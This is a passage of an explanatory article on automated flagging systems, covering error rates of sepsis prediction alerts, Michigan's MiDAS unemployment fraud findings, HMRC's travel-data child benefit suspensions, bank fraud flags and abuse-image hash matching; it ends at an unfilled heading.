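Most of this drop comes from the deadline. When Wong and colleagues still judged each score separately but counted sepsis at any later time in the stay, the PPV was between 13% and 26%, the same range as for whole stays. A high score therefore identifies patients at risk much better than it predicts when they will become septic. The whole-stay figure is the relevant one when an alert puts a patient on a list for closer observation, but the four-hour figure is more relevant when the alert is supposed to start antibiotics immediately.

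But the four-hour figure can exaggerate the number of interruptions. A patient whose score stays high for six hours contributes 24 high scores, and few hospitals would let the software send a nurse 24 messages about one patient. Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent just after admission and then gradually declined. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have substantially reduced the total, but the remaining alerts would still have had a low PPV.

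A preprint on three hospitals near Boston also shows the gap between the two ways of counting. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays during which Epic's model ran silently. Per stay, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. They also evaluated the model hour by hour, using the highest score from the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The hourly PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who needs five minutes to check each alert would spend two hours on those 24.

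Tuttle and colleagues also measured the model's discrimination, its ability to give higher scores to patients who will develop sepsis than to those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.86 when calculated per stay but only 0.62 when calculated hour by hour.

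They argue that the per-stay method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays were too short to leave much time for a false alert. Their median length was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

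The hour-by-hour method may also be too harsh because it compares patients at the same point in their stay, so the model gets no credit for giving higher scores soon after admission, when most sepsis begins. The Boston hospitals also used Epic's general version of the model, without training it on their own patients. The locally trained version at Mass General Brigham had an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis in the next eight hours, though Dutta and colleagues calculated it differently. So 0.62 isn't a reliable estimate for another hospital's model, and a per-stay AUC of 0.86 may not describe the alerts its nurses will see.

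### How muting hides the true alert

Muting repeat alerts to reduce false alarms can worsen an alert system's performance. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance.

Suppose a frail patient arrives at 8 a.m. with a high score because of long-standing kidney disease. The software alerts the nurse, who finds no infection. It then sends no more alerts about this patient until 4 p.m. At noon the patient develops an infection, which becomes sepsis by 3 p.m., but the nurse gets no alert even though the score is high all afternoon. A healthier patient in the next bed, whose score crosses the threshold for the first time at noon, sets off an alert that turns out to be false.

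Muting does the most damage because early false alerts are common among patients who later develop sepsis. It therefore disproportionately affects the patients at greatest risk, which it wouldn't do if false alerts were random. The absence of an alert can mean either that a patient has a low score or that an alert a few hours ago muted later ones.

The simulation probably overstates the danger on a real ward. A nurse who checked the patient at 8 a.m. may watch them more closely for the rest of the day, so the first alert can still help while repeats are muted. The researchers couldn't measure this because they had only the model's silent scores. However, staff can't rely on memory across a change of shift. A hospital that wants fewer repeats could let a marked rise in the score override the mute. A shorter mute would also hide fewer true alerts, but it would interrupt staff more often.

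This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' finding that silencing greatly reduces the number of alerts. They counted how many alerts remained and how often those were right, whereas the AUC also reflects the patients for whom the software gave no alert. A hospital that measures only the number of alerts will see silencing as a success.

### A trial that made the alerts visible

We can't tell from error rates whether alerts help patients, because the benefit of a few early treatments could outweigh the harm of many unnecessary blood tests. Finding out requires comparing patients' outcomes with and without alerts, and good comparisons are scarce. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reviewed 22 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial.

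SCREEN, a much larger randomised trial, followed 60,055 patients on ordinary wards in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Its alert used a simple rule, not a learned model. It fired when a patient met at least two of three criteria for breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state within 12 hours, according to the summary by Critical Care Reviews. The software ran on every ward from the start, but at first it kept the alerts hidden. In a stepped-wedge design, groups of wards then switched to visible alerts one after another, in random order, until all had them. Visible alerts went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to acknowledge them, record their assessment and act if necessary, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

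| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 |
| Vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 |
| New multidrug-resistant organisms | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 |
| Code-blue calls (for cardiac or respiratory arrest) | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
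| New C. difficile infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |

The first two ratios are relative risks and the others are odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with visible alerts, after the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and between periods.

Almost exactly the same share of patients died with visible alerts as with hidden ones, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. The results differ because most patients with hidden alerts entered the trial before or early in the COVID-19 pandemic, while most of those with visible alerts entered later. On admission, 11.8% of the later group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the earlier one. If the later patients were sicker, an equal death rate would be consistent with a benefit from the alerts.

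The researchers specified this adjustment before seeing the deaths, in the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*. But the entire benefit depends on it. A ratio of 0.85 implies that about 3.7% of the later patients would have died if their alerts had stayed hidden, whereas only 3.1% of the earlier patients died. If the statistical model overestimated how much the pandemic raised the risk, the benefit shrinks or disappears.

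A doctor's critique in Sensible Medicine, *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, calls the benefit minuscule and puts the crude reduction in deaths at 0.1 percentage points, but the crude death rate was very slightly higher with visible alerts. The critique's stronger objection is that the trial counted a patient who left hospital alive and died at home a week later as a survivor.

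Sensible Medicine interprets the extra code-blue calls, kidney treatment and C. difficile infections as signs of overtreatment. This is plausible for C. difficile, because antibiotics are a well-known cause. Overtreatment fits less well with the fall in resistant organisms, which heavier antibiotic use should have increased. The extra code-blue calls are even harder to interpret because, according to *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, they may reflect staff calling for help sooner after an alert rather than a real rise in cardiac arrests.

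The adjusted fall in deaths and the adjusted harms come from similar statistical models, so doubts about the first are a reason for caution about the second. The crude figures also show the harms, but not the fall in deaths. However, a sicker group of pandemic patients would have needed more kidney treatment and emergency calls even without alerts.

Among patients in the trial who triggered an alert, 14.4% of those with visible alerts got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those with hidden ones. In the same period, 14.2% of the visible-alert group had lactate tests, compared with 10.3% of the hidden-alert group. Over the whole ward stay, 80.8% started new antibiotics with visible alerts and 72.2% with hidden ones, so the visible alerts can account for at most a modest part of the antibiotic use. SCREEN measures the combined effect of true and false alerts on whole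 wards, so it can't show how many of the extra treatments went to people without sepsis.

### Comparing patients before and after

Most hospitals evaluate an alert by comparing patients from before and after its introduction. HealthDay reports that a sepsis tool developed by Johns Hopkins University and cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration in May 2026 has reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. The figure comes from the university. Alerts can lower the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis without saving anyone, because they lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, the rate is 20%. If alerts add 50 patients with mild cases and one of them dies, the rate falls to 14%, even though the original 20 still died. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier before-and-after study that credited a sepsis alert with 44%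 lower odds of death.

A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, avoids the problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. It covers 101,138 stays in one health system, including 14,254 after Epic's model became visible to clinicians in August 2024. The researchers trained statistical models on the earlier patients to estimate what would have happened to the later ones without the alerts. By that estimate, 47.0% of the later patients would have received antibiotics and 1.82% would have died. In fact, 43.5% received antibiotics, about 500 fewer people than estimated, and 1.21% died.

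The alerts probably don't explain the whole fall in deaths. Sepsis is involved in about 35% of deaths in American hospitals, according to ISRCTN's *Effect of automated real-time feedback on early sepsis care* (2022). If that share held here, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis to cut all deaths by a third. More likely, the later patients were healthier than the models assumed, or something else in the hospitals improved. The later period covered only four months, from late August to late December, while the earlier one covered more than a year.

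The same doubt applies to the antibiotic estimate of 47.0%, which comes from the same method. Still, antibiotic use also fell in the unadjusted figures, and SCREEN's adjusted results showed slightly more antibiotic-free days when the alerts were visible. A hospital that introduces alerts therefore won't necessarily give more patients antibiotics. One possible explanation is that clinicians withhold antibiotics when a patient they were unsure about has a low score, but neither study tested this.

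Hospitals have adopted sepsis prediction models without waiting for firmer evidence. Wong and colleagues report that Epic had counted 731 hospitals using the new version of its model by August 2025. A position paper on sepsis care, summarised by Guideline Central, lists automated prediction tools as promising but doesn't recommend them for routine use. Its panel scored each strategy on likely impact, feasibility, cost and risk of unintended consequences, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026).

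### Trials that assign patients at random

Randomly assigning individual patients during the same months can avoid SCREEN's problem with the calendar. SEPTIC, a trial run by Columbia University in New York, did this with pop-up alerts based on SIRS, a set of general signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heartbeat. It assigned each patient to one of four groups, with the alert going to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or nobody. The emergency department part enrolled 25,668 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*. The ward part included another 12,284 patients and ended in July 2024, according to BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*.

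The registry entries list both parts as completed but give no results, and the only publication in the copy on Syfrah is the trial's protocol. According to MedPath, the main outcome is the share of patients who get a standard sepsis bundle within three hours. Many people with a fever and a fast heartbeat don't have sepsis, so even a good result could come partly from alerts speeding up treatment that some patients don't need. The same nurses and doctors may also treat patients from several groups, and what they learn from alerts about one patient could change how they treat another.

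The University of Maryland is testing a different sepsis score in a trial with 150,000 planned participants, according to ClinicalTrialsFind's *Sepsis Early Prediction System Score (SEPSys Score) and RESCUE Score*. This is another stepped-wedge trial, so its results will again depend on how well the researchers adjust for changes over time.

Some hospitals let an alert call a team of specialists to the bedside. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) evaluates a score for general deterioration, not sepsis alone, that automatically notified a rapid response team. The team was called out more often and fewer inpatients died, but this association doesn't establish that the extra visits reduced deaths.

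Tundra Space's *Hospital-Onset Sepsis Systematic Detection and Structured Interventions* describes a planned trial of such a response at OHSU, one of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The trial will cover sepsis that begins in hospital. When a patient's score on a commercial sepsis model crosses the threshold, a computer will randomly assign the patient to the new pathway or to current care, in which no alert goes out. In the new pathway, the software will alert the bedside nurse and order a lactate test and a blood count. The nurse can call in a critical care team or decline and record a reason. If the nurse doesn't respond in time, the software will page the team. The team will examine the patient and can order treatment, including antibiotics.

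The design matches each step to the strength of the evidence better than a rule that orders antibiotics directly. A high score alone leads only to blood tests. If nobody answers, clinicians visit the patient by default and can still decide that the alert was false. Many of these visits will probably be to patients without sepsis. Three-quarters of the patients flagged at OHSU in Wong and colleagues' study never developed it, and sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

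The trial plans to enrol 3,700 patients and compare their condition five days after the score crossed the threshold, on a scale from discharge to death. It will also examine whether the pathway leads to unnecessary antibiotics, which makes it a more direct test of the harm from false alerts than SCREEN was. It can't separate the value of the score from that of the team, because a visit from critical care specialists might help many sick patients, however the hospital chose them. The registry entry, last updated on 4 September 2026, lists the trial as not yet recruiting, with a planned start on 1 October 2026 and completion in December 2027.

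## How do fraud flags stop payments and close accounts?

Fraud flags can be harder to check than sepsis alerts, because a nurse can examine the patient, while an agency may have only an email or postal address, which could be out of date. Benefit agencies and banks often stop payments or reclaim money anyway, and leave the person flagged to prove that they did nothing wrong.

### Michigan: from a wage record to a fraud finding

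From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find and punish fraud by unemployment claimants. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a contractor had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Staff had considered such findings too harsh.

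MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages employers reported each quarter, and flagged anyone who had received both in the same quarter. This included many honest claimants, because people often lose their jobs partway through a quarter. If an employer hadn't broken the wages down by week, the program divided them equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. The program would credit her with $500 in every week, so she would appear to have worked while claiming.

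The program then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally provided false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. A claimant who denied giving false information but chose "I needed the money" from the list of reasons was found to have committed intentional fraud. So was anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

Many people had little chance of replying in time. The program searched six years of claims, so some of the people it flagged had long since stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to check their online accounts. The email that told them to log in didn't mention fraud. When the post office returned a letter as undeliverable, the program kept sending mail to the same address.

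Fraud under Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation, and MiDAS had no means of judging intent. A wage record can suggest that the agency overpaid someone, but the program's rules turned that suspicion into a finding that the claimant had intended to deceive. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment, with interest at 1% a month. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could seize their tax refunds and garnish their wages.

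Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Her case was only partly automatic, since an examiner had opened it after a former employer claimed she had left her job voluntarily. She said she hadn't known about the questionnaire, though records show that someone checked her online account 22 times between its arrival and the fraud finding.

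Staff could carry out almost any step of the process, but when they decided whether a claimant had committed fraud, they could use the program's if-then rules. A reviewer who applies those rules to the program's data will reach the same answer, so this kind of review can't filter out false alerts.

### How many of Michigan's findings were wrong?

Michigan reviewed its fraud findings in two stages. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind the well-known 93% figure, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

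| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early review of automated findings | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: resolved by the computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: flagged by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In the final review, the state reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70%. This figure is a share of fraud findings, not of honest claimants, so it is not a false-positive rate.

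According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversals in the final review concerned people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The 93% therefore doesn't mean that nearly everyone had been entitled to the money. In most of the reversed cases there had been an overpayment, but it was wrongly flagged as fraud, and most of the punishment depended on the fraud finding. For an honest mistake over the same sum, Cahoo would have owed at most $7,095, rather than $35,475.

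The reviewers also reversed every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. That was fair, since the agency had no other evidence of intent, but some people who had committed fraud probably had their findings reversed too. The figures therefore show how often the agency had failed to establish fraud, but the number of honest people among the accused remains unknown.

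Estimates of the extent of the automation differ. The state's final review classified 64% of the findings as "resolved by way of computer program", but the agency estimated that only about 14.8% potentially came from what plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit called "auto-adjudication".

The system ran for nearly two years despite doubts inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling in the case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, published by FindLaw. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no power to stop a collection. When claimants called to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

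The agency also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. Michigan Public (2016) reported that penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just used $10 million of that money to help balance the state budget. This doesn't prove that anyone kept the system running for the money. The agency's director switched off the automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

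### The lawsuits

A group of claimants had sued state officials in federal court that April. In a February 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review the automated findings. The agreement also made permanent the changes the agency had introduced after August 2015, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

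Refunds don't compensate someone for a lost home or a bankruptcy. In a separate case, Grant Bauserman and others sought damages for violations of their rights under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people can sue the state for money over such violations in most circumstances, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*.

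Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs had less success. The district judge refused to let them represent everyone with a MiDAS fraud finding, about 67,000 people by their estimate, because the program had treated people in different ways. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to two agency supervisors (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, on FindLaw). The court gave weight to the fact that the four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them, and that the state took their money months or years after it had sent notices and offered an appeal. It contrasted this with cutting off payments that someone still receives, which the US Supreme Court had long said requires a hearing first. In Britain, the tax authority cut off current payments on the day it opened an enquiry.

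### Britain: a flight out and no flight back

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC may not hear from them until the child turns 16. If a family moves abroad without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. To find such families, HMRC had the Home Office, the interior ministry, match claimants against airline data and return the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, examined the scheme in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

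The data came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who had booked a flight and never boarded it. The UK doesn't collect border-control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data on arrivals weren't available on the systems it used to share data. The match also covered only flights. Someone who flew to France and came home by ferry, or flew from Belfast and returned through Dublin and over the land border, had a recorded departure but no recorded return, so the matching program couldn't distinguish them from someone who had emigrated.

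Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to her about the trip two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. Simon Pilbrow and his family flew from Heathrow to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew back to Heathrow. HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

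HMRC knew that the travel data alone weren't enough. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked each person's tax records in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, and dropped anyone who was evidently still working in the UK. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the rest and asked them for evidence.

The pilot used a random sample of 200,000 claimants, so it gives a rare estimate of a real detector's error rates. The match flagged 2,245 people whom HMRC later judged ineligible and 1,938 whom it cleared. The false-positive rate was therefore about 1%, as in the running example. The PPV was 54%, compared with 8.3% in that example, because the base rate was about eleven times as high, with at least 1.1% of the sample ineligible.

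### What changed in the rollout

HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 and had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by October. It used temporary staff because the experienced compliance staff it had planned to use weren't available in time. Managers thought the PAYE check was too complicated for the temporary staff, so they moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. Staff agreed to this change at a workshop in May 2025. No single senior official was in charge of the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

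Claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, now got a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. The match period also grew from 12 months to five years. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The pilot's 12-month limit would have excluded the trips that the Vincent and Pilbrow families had booked for 2023. The longer period also included absences from before the child in question was born.

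The National Audit Office compared the results as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible after suspension | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Judged ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

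HMRC therefore suspended payments to 14,156 claimants whom it later cleared, or 59% of the total. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives a figure of "over 8000", which seems to leave out those cleared by the PAYE check.

If HMRC had first done the missing check, which has received most of the blame, it would have spared 5,327 (38%) of the 14,156 eligible families who lost their payments. The other 8,829 would still have lost theirs. Among the decided cases, the share of suspensions that were correct (the PPV) would have risen from 39% to 51%. In the pilot, which included the check, nearly four in ten suspensions fell on eligible people, and HMRC had taken the pilot's results as support for suspending payments immediately.

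HMRC told the auditors it hadn't automated these decisions, because staff made each suspension by hand. But without the tax records, staff had little besides the travel match to judge by. After some training, the same temporary staff later did a simplified PAYE check, which suggests HMRC could have kept a simplified version of the check from the start.

### How reliable are the British results?

The final figures contain errors in both directions. After calls from claimants rose in October, HMRC began letting them confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. This probably cleared some people who really had moved abroad. The simplified PAYE check also favoured claimants.

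HMRC ended child benefit payments to people who didn't reply. In January 2026, its chief executive told MPs that 5,600 customers hadn't responded to letters or calls and that HMRC considered them to have left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). HMRC had found only 1,109 other cases non-compliant at that point. Silence is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because a family that has emigrated won't be at its British address to open the letter, but a family that has moved within Britain could miss it for the same reason.

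HMRC also had trouble counting its mistakes. According to a summary in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC reported 17,000 restored claims in January, then found recording errors and told MPs in March that 13,700 claimants were eligible and 9,600 were not. By April, the number judged ineligible had fallen to 9,010, and HMRC had reopened 507 cases because the claimants challenged its decision.

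HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It put the PAYE check back at the beginning and added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the travel data. It stopped pursuing Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, and cases in which the child was born after the absence. Claimants now get a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first and about 100 a week from late April.

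That pace is too slow for HMRC's savings forecast, which assumes about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. HMRC found roughly 9,500 in the first rollout. If half of all enquiries involve an ineligible claimant, HMRC would have to open more than 600 enquiries a week for four years to find the rest. It plans to expand gradually as it gains confidence in the process, but a similar expansion led to the shortage of experienced staff in 2025.

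### What does it cost to keep paying?

HMRC loses an estimated £270 million a year to child benefit fraud and error of all kinds, and money paid to someone who has moved abroad may be hard to recover. HMRC estimates the savings from the first rollout at £60 million, even with its mistakes. The National Audit Office thinks HMRC should continue to use such data, but more carefully.

Nearly all of those savings come from ending payments that might have continued for years, so they don't depend on stopping the payments in the first week. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children gets £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. If every family in the rollout had two children, paying the 9,010 ineligible claimants for an extra month would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the savings. On the same assumption, HMRC withheld about £2.8 million from the 14,156 eligible claimants for each month the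 suspensions lasted.

HMRC paid that money back, but too late to help any parent who couldn't buy food in October. It also handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme. By April 2026, it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. The total may be low more because few people applied than because few suffered, since claimants had to show financial loss or distress.

Michigan had even less reason to hurry, because MiDAS searched for overpayments up to six years old, and Cahoo and the other remaining plaintiffs were no longer receiving benefits. The agency could have spent another month trying to reach them at almost no cost.

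Paying before checking can lead to large losses when claims are new and the claimants unknown. During the pandemic, the same Michigan agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Bridge Michigan reports a much larger estimate by the state's auditor, $10.2 billion, for payments to people who were "either ineligible or potentially ineligible". That estimate includes people whose eligibility was only in doubt, so it doesn't measure fraud. Still, checking identity before the first payment prevents a criminal from collecting a few payments under a stolen identity and vanishing. A family that has received child benefit at the same address for eight years poses a much smaller risk.

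### Banks and stolen money

Banks have a stronger reason to act quickly, because a thief can take the whole sum at once and move it on within minutes. In 2024, criminals stole £450.7 million in Britain by tricking people into sending them money, according to GB News' *Bank wrongly rejects fraud refunds for more than 1,000 customers*. There were 185,733 cases, with an average loss of about £2,400. Banks reimbursed £267.1 million of the stolen money, and rules introduced that year require them to reimburse most victims.

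Those rules protect victims, but they also make a missed fraud more expensive for a bank without changing the cost of a false alert. A bank that lets a fraudulent payment through may have to refund £2,400, whereas one that freezes an honest customer's account risks a complaint. A bank that sets its thresholds to minimise its own costs will therefore tolerate many false alerts.

Transaction monitoring software looks for payments that don't fit a customer's habits and for patterns such as money that arrives and leaves on the same day. A flag can lead the bank to hold one payment, freeze the account, close it, or report the customer to a shared fraud database. These actions differ greatly in how much they harm an honest customer. A held payment delays one purchase or transfer, while a freeze also cuts off the customer's wages and stops them from paying rent or buying food.

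Holding a suspicious payment is often enough to prevent a loss. In the running example, suppose each flag concerns a single payment of £2,400. Holding all 10,890 payments keeps about £2.2 million from the thieves. Freezing the customers' accounts as well would protect more money only if the thieves could try again. A freeze is easier to justify if the account seems to be receiving stolen money, because the next transfer out could make that money impossible to recover.

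Customers often can't find out why the bank has acted. In Britain, once bank staff have reported a suspicion of money laundering to the authorities, they commit an offence if they reveal this in a way that could harm an investigation. The rule exists because a real launderer who learned of the report could move the money or destroy evidence, but it also prevents an honest customer from answering the suspicion. Someone who deposited the proceeds from selling a car could clear up the matter with a receipt, but only if the bank asks about the deposit. The law allows the bank to ask where the money came from, as long as it doesn't mention any report.

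Complaint figures give some idea of scale but don't show how often banks wrongly freeze or close accounts. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* lists 32,900 complaints about current accounts and 8,900 about electronic money in the year to March 2026. These totals include disputes unrelated to freezes or closures. Many customers whose accounts are wrongly frozen never reach the ombudsman, and some people who do complain are fraudsters. Calculating a PPV would require the number of alerts and the outcome of each, which banks don't generally publish.

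The ombudsman's cases also show the harm done when banks let scam payments through. The ombudsman received 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025, about 20,000 of them from people who had authorised a payment as part of a scam, according to MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*. Most of those people would presumably have wanted their bank to question the payment.

### Markers at other banks

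A closed account does more harm when the customer can't quickly open another. A marker at Cifas, the national fraud database, can stop them from doing so, and may have stopped the man who discovered Virgin Money's marker only after losing his main account at another bank. The Financial Ombudsman Service says it hears from thousands of people who are unhappy about such markers.

Suppose the company in the running example lodged a marker for every account its careful clerk confirmed as bad. It would warn other firms about 810 fraudulent customers and 500 honest ones. Those 500 would then have trouble finding an account to receive their wages, although a PPV of 62% might have seemed good enough for holding a payment. A bank they apply to sees only the marker, not the transactions behind it.

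A fraud marker prevents losses, because a fraudster expelled by one bank could otherwise start again at the next. That next bank could still offer a basic account with limits on transfers while it asks for the evidence behind the marker. The customer could then receive wages and pay rent, and the bank would have little money at risk.

### A message to the cardholder

Many people have had a card payment declined and received a text message a few seconds later asking whether the payment was theirs. They reply "yes", try again, and the payment goes through. The detector has made the same kind of error as one that freezes an honest customer's account, but the customer loses about a minute. If this happens to 9,990 honest customers, they lose about 167 hours in total, compared with about 274 years if each loses their account for ten days.

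The message works well because it reaches the cardholder, who knows whether the payment is genuine and, if the card is stolen, wants the bank to know. Suppose 95% of honest cardholders confirm the payment in time, and thieves confirm only 2% of the fraudulent ones. The bank then blocks 882 of the 900 fraudulent payments and about 500 honest ones, which raises the PPV from 8.3% to 64%. The 500 customers who missed the message each have one payment blocked, and they can pay with another card or answer the message later. In Michigan, by contrast, failing to respond led to a fraud finding and a penalty.

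A benefit agency or a bank that suspects money laundering can't copy the card check directly, because the person who would answer the message is the suspect. A guilty claimant will also reply "yes, I live here", so the agency has to ask for evidence that someone abroad would struggle to supply, such as recent payslips. Under its new procedure, HMRC follows the more useful part of the card check and asks claimants before it stops their payments.

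The message also fails when a criminal has persuaded the customer to make the payment. The customer believes they are paying a builder or moving their savings to safety, so they confirm it. If 80% of scam victims confirm, the bank blocks only 180 of 900 fraudulent payments, along with the same 500 honest ones, and the PPV falls to 26%. A bank could hold such a payment for a few hours and phone the customer with specific questions about the person they are paying, while the customer's wages and rent go through as usual.

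## How do moderation flags lead to lost accounts and police reports?

Online platforms also act on suspicion, usually by deleting a post or closing an account. A bank customer can answer a fraud flag with a payslip or a text message, but platforms often don't tell users which post broke the rules, so users have nothing specific to dispute. If a platform suspects child sexual abuse, American law also requires it to report the suspicion, which can lead to a police investigation.

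### Known files and new ones

File matching finds copies of images and videos already confirmed as abuse material. A program turns each file into a short code, called a hash, and compares the hash with a list of hashes of known files. The simplest hashes match only exact copies. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, also recognises resized or slightly altered copies.

Chance errors are extremely rare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning of private messages, cites an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches at most one file in 50 billion. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. Even if PhotoDNA checked 9.6 billion items every year, that error rate would produce about one false match every five years.

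Yet Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 files that its matching software flagged in the EU in 2024. At a rate of one error in 50 billion files, the software would have to scan about 500 billion files to make ten chance errors, or more than a thousand for every person in the EU. Wrong entries on the list and disagreements about whether a file is illegal are more likely causes. Wrong entries also cause errors in number-plate readers, which can read a plate correctly but match it to a bad record.

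The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains one of these lists in the United States. Its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, so a wrong entry could cause the same false alert on dozens of platforms.

File matching can't find new images, so companies look for those with classifiers, programs that learn from examples and estimate how likely a file is to show abuse. A classifier can find a victim nobody knew about, but it can also flag a photo of a baby in the bath or one a parent took to show a doctor a rash, because the context that makes such a photo innocent usually isn't in the photo.

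The Commission's report confuses a classifier's precision, another name for its PPV, with its false-positive rate. It says that a classifier made by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, can run at 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". If the classifier catches 90% of abuse images, both figures can be true only if about one file in ten is abuse material. In Microsoft's count, the share was about one in 370,000. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier would wrongly flag 9.6 million of Microsoft's files and correctly flag about 23,000, for a PPV of 0.2%. To reach 99% precision there, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 40 million. Microsoft's count leaves out any abuse material it missed, but the true share would have to be tens of thousands of times higher to reach one in ten.

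### From a flag to the police

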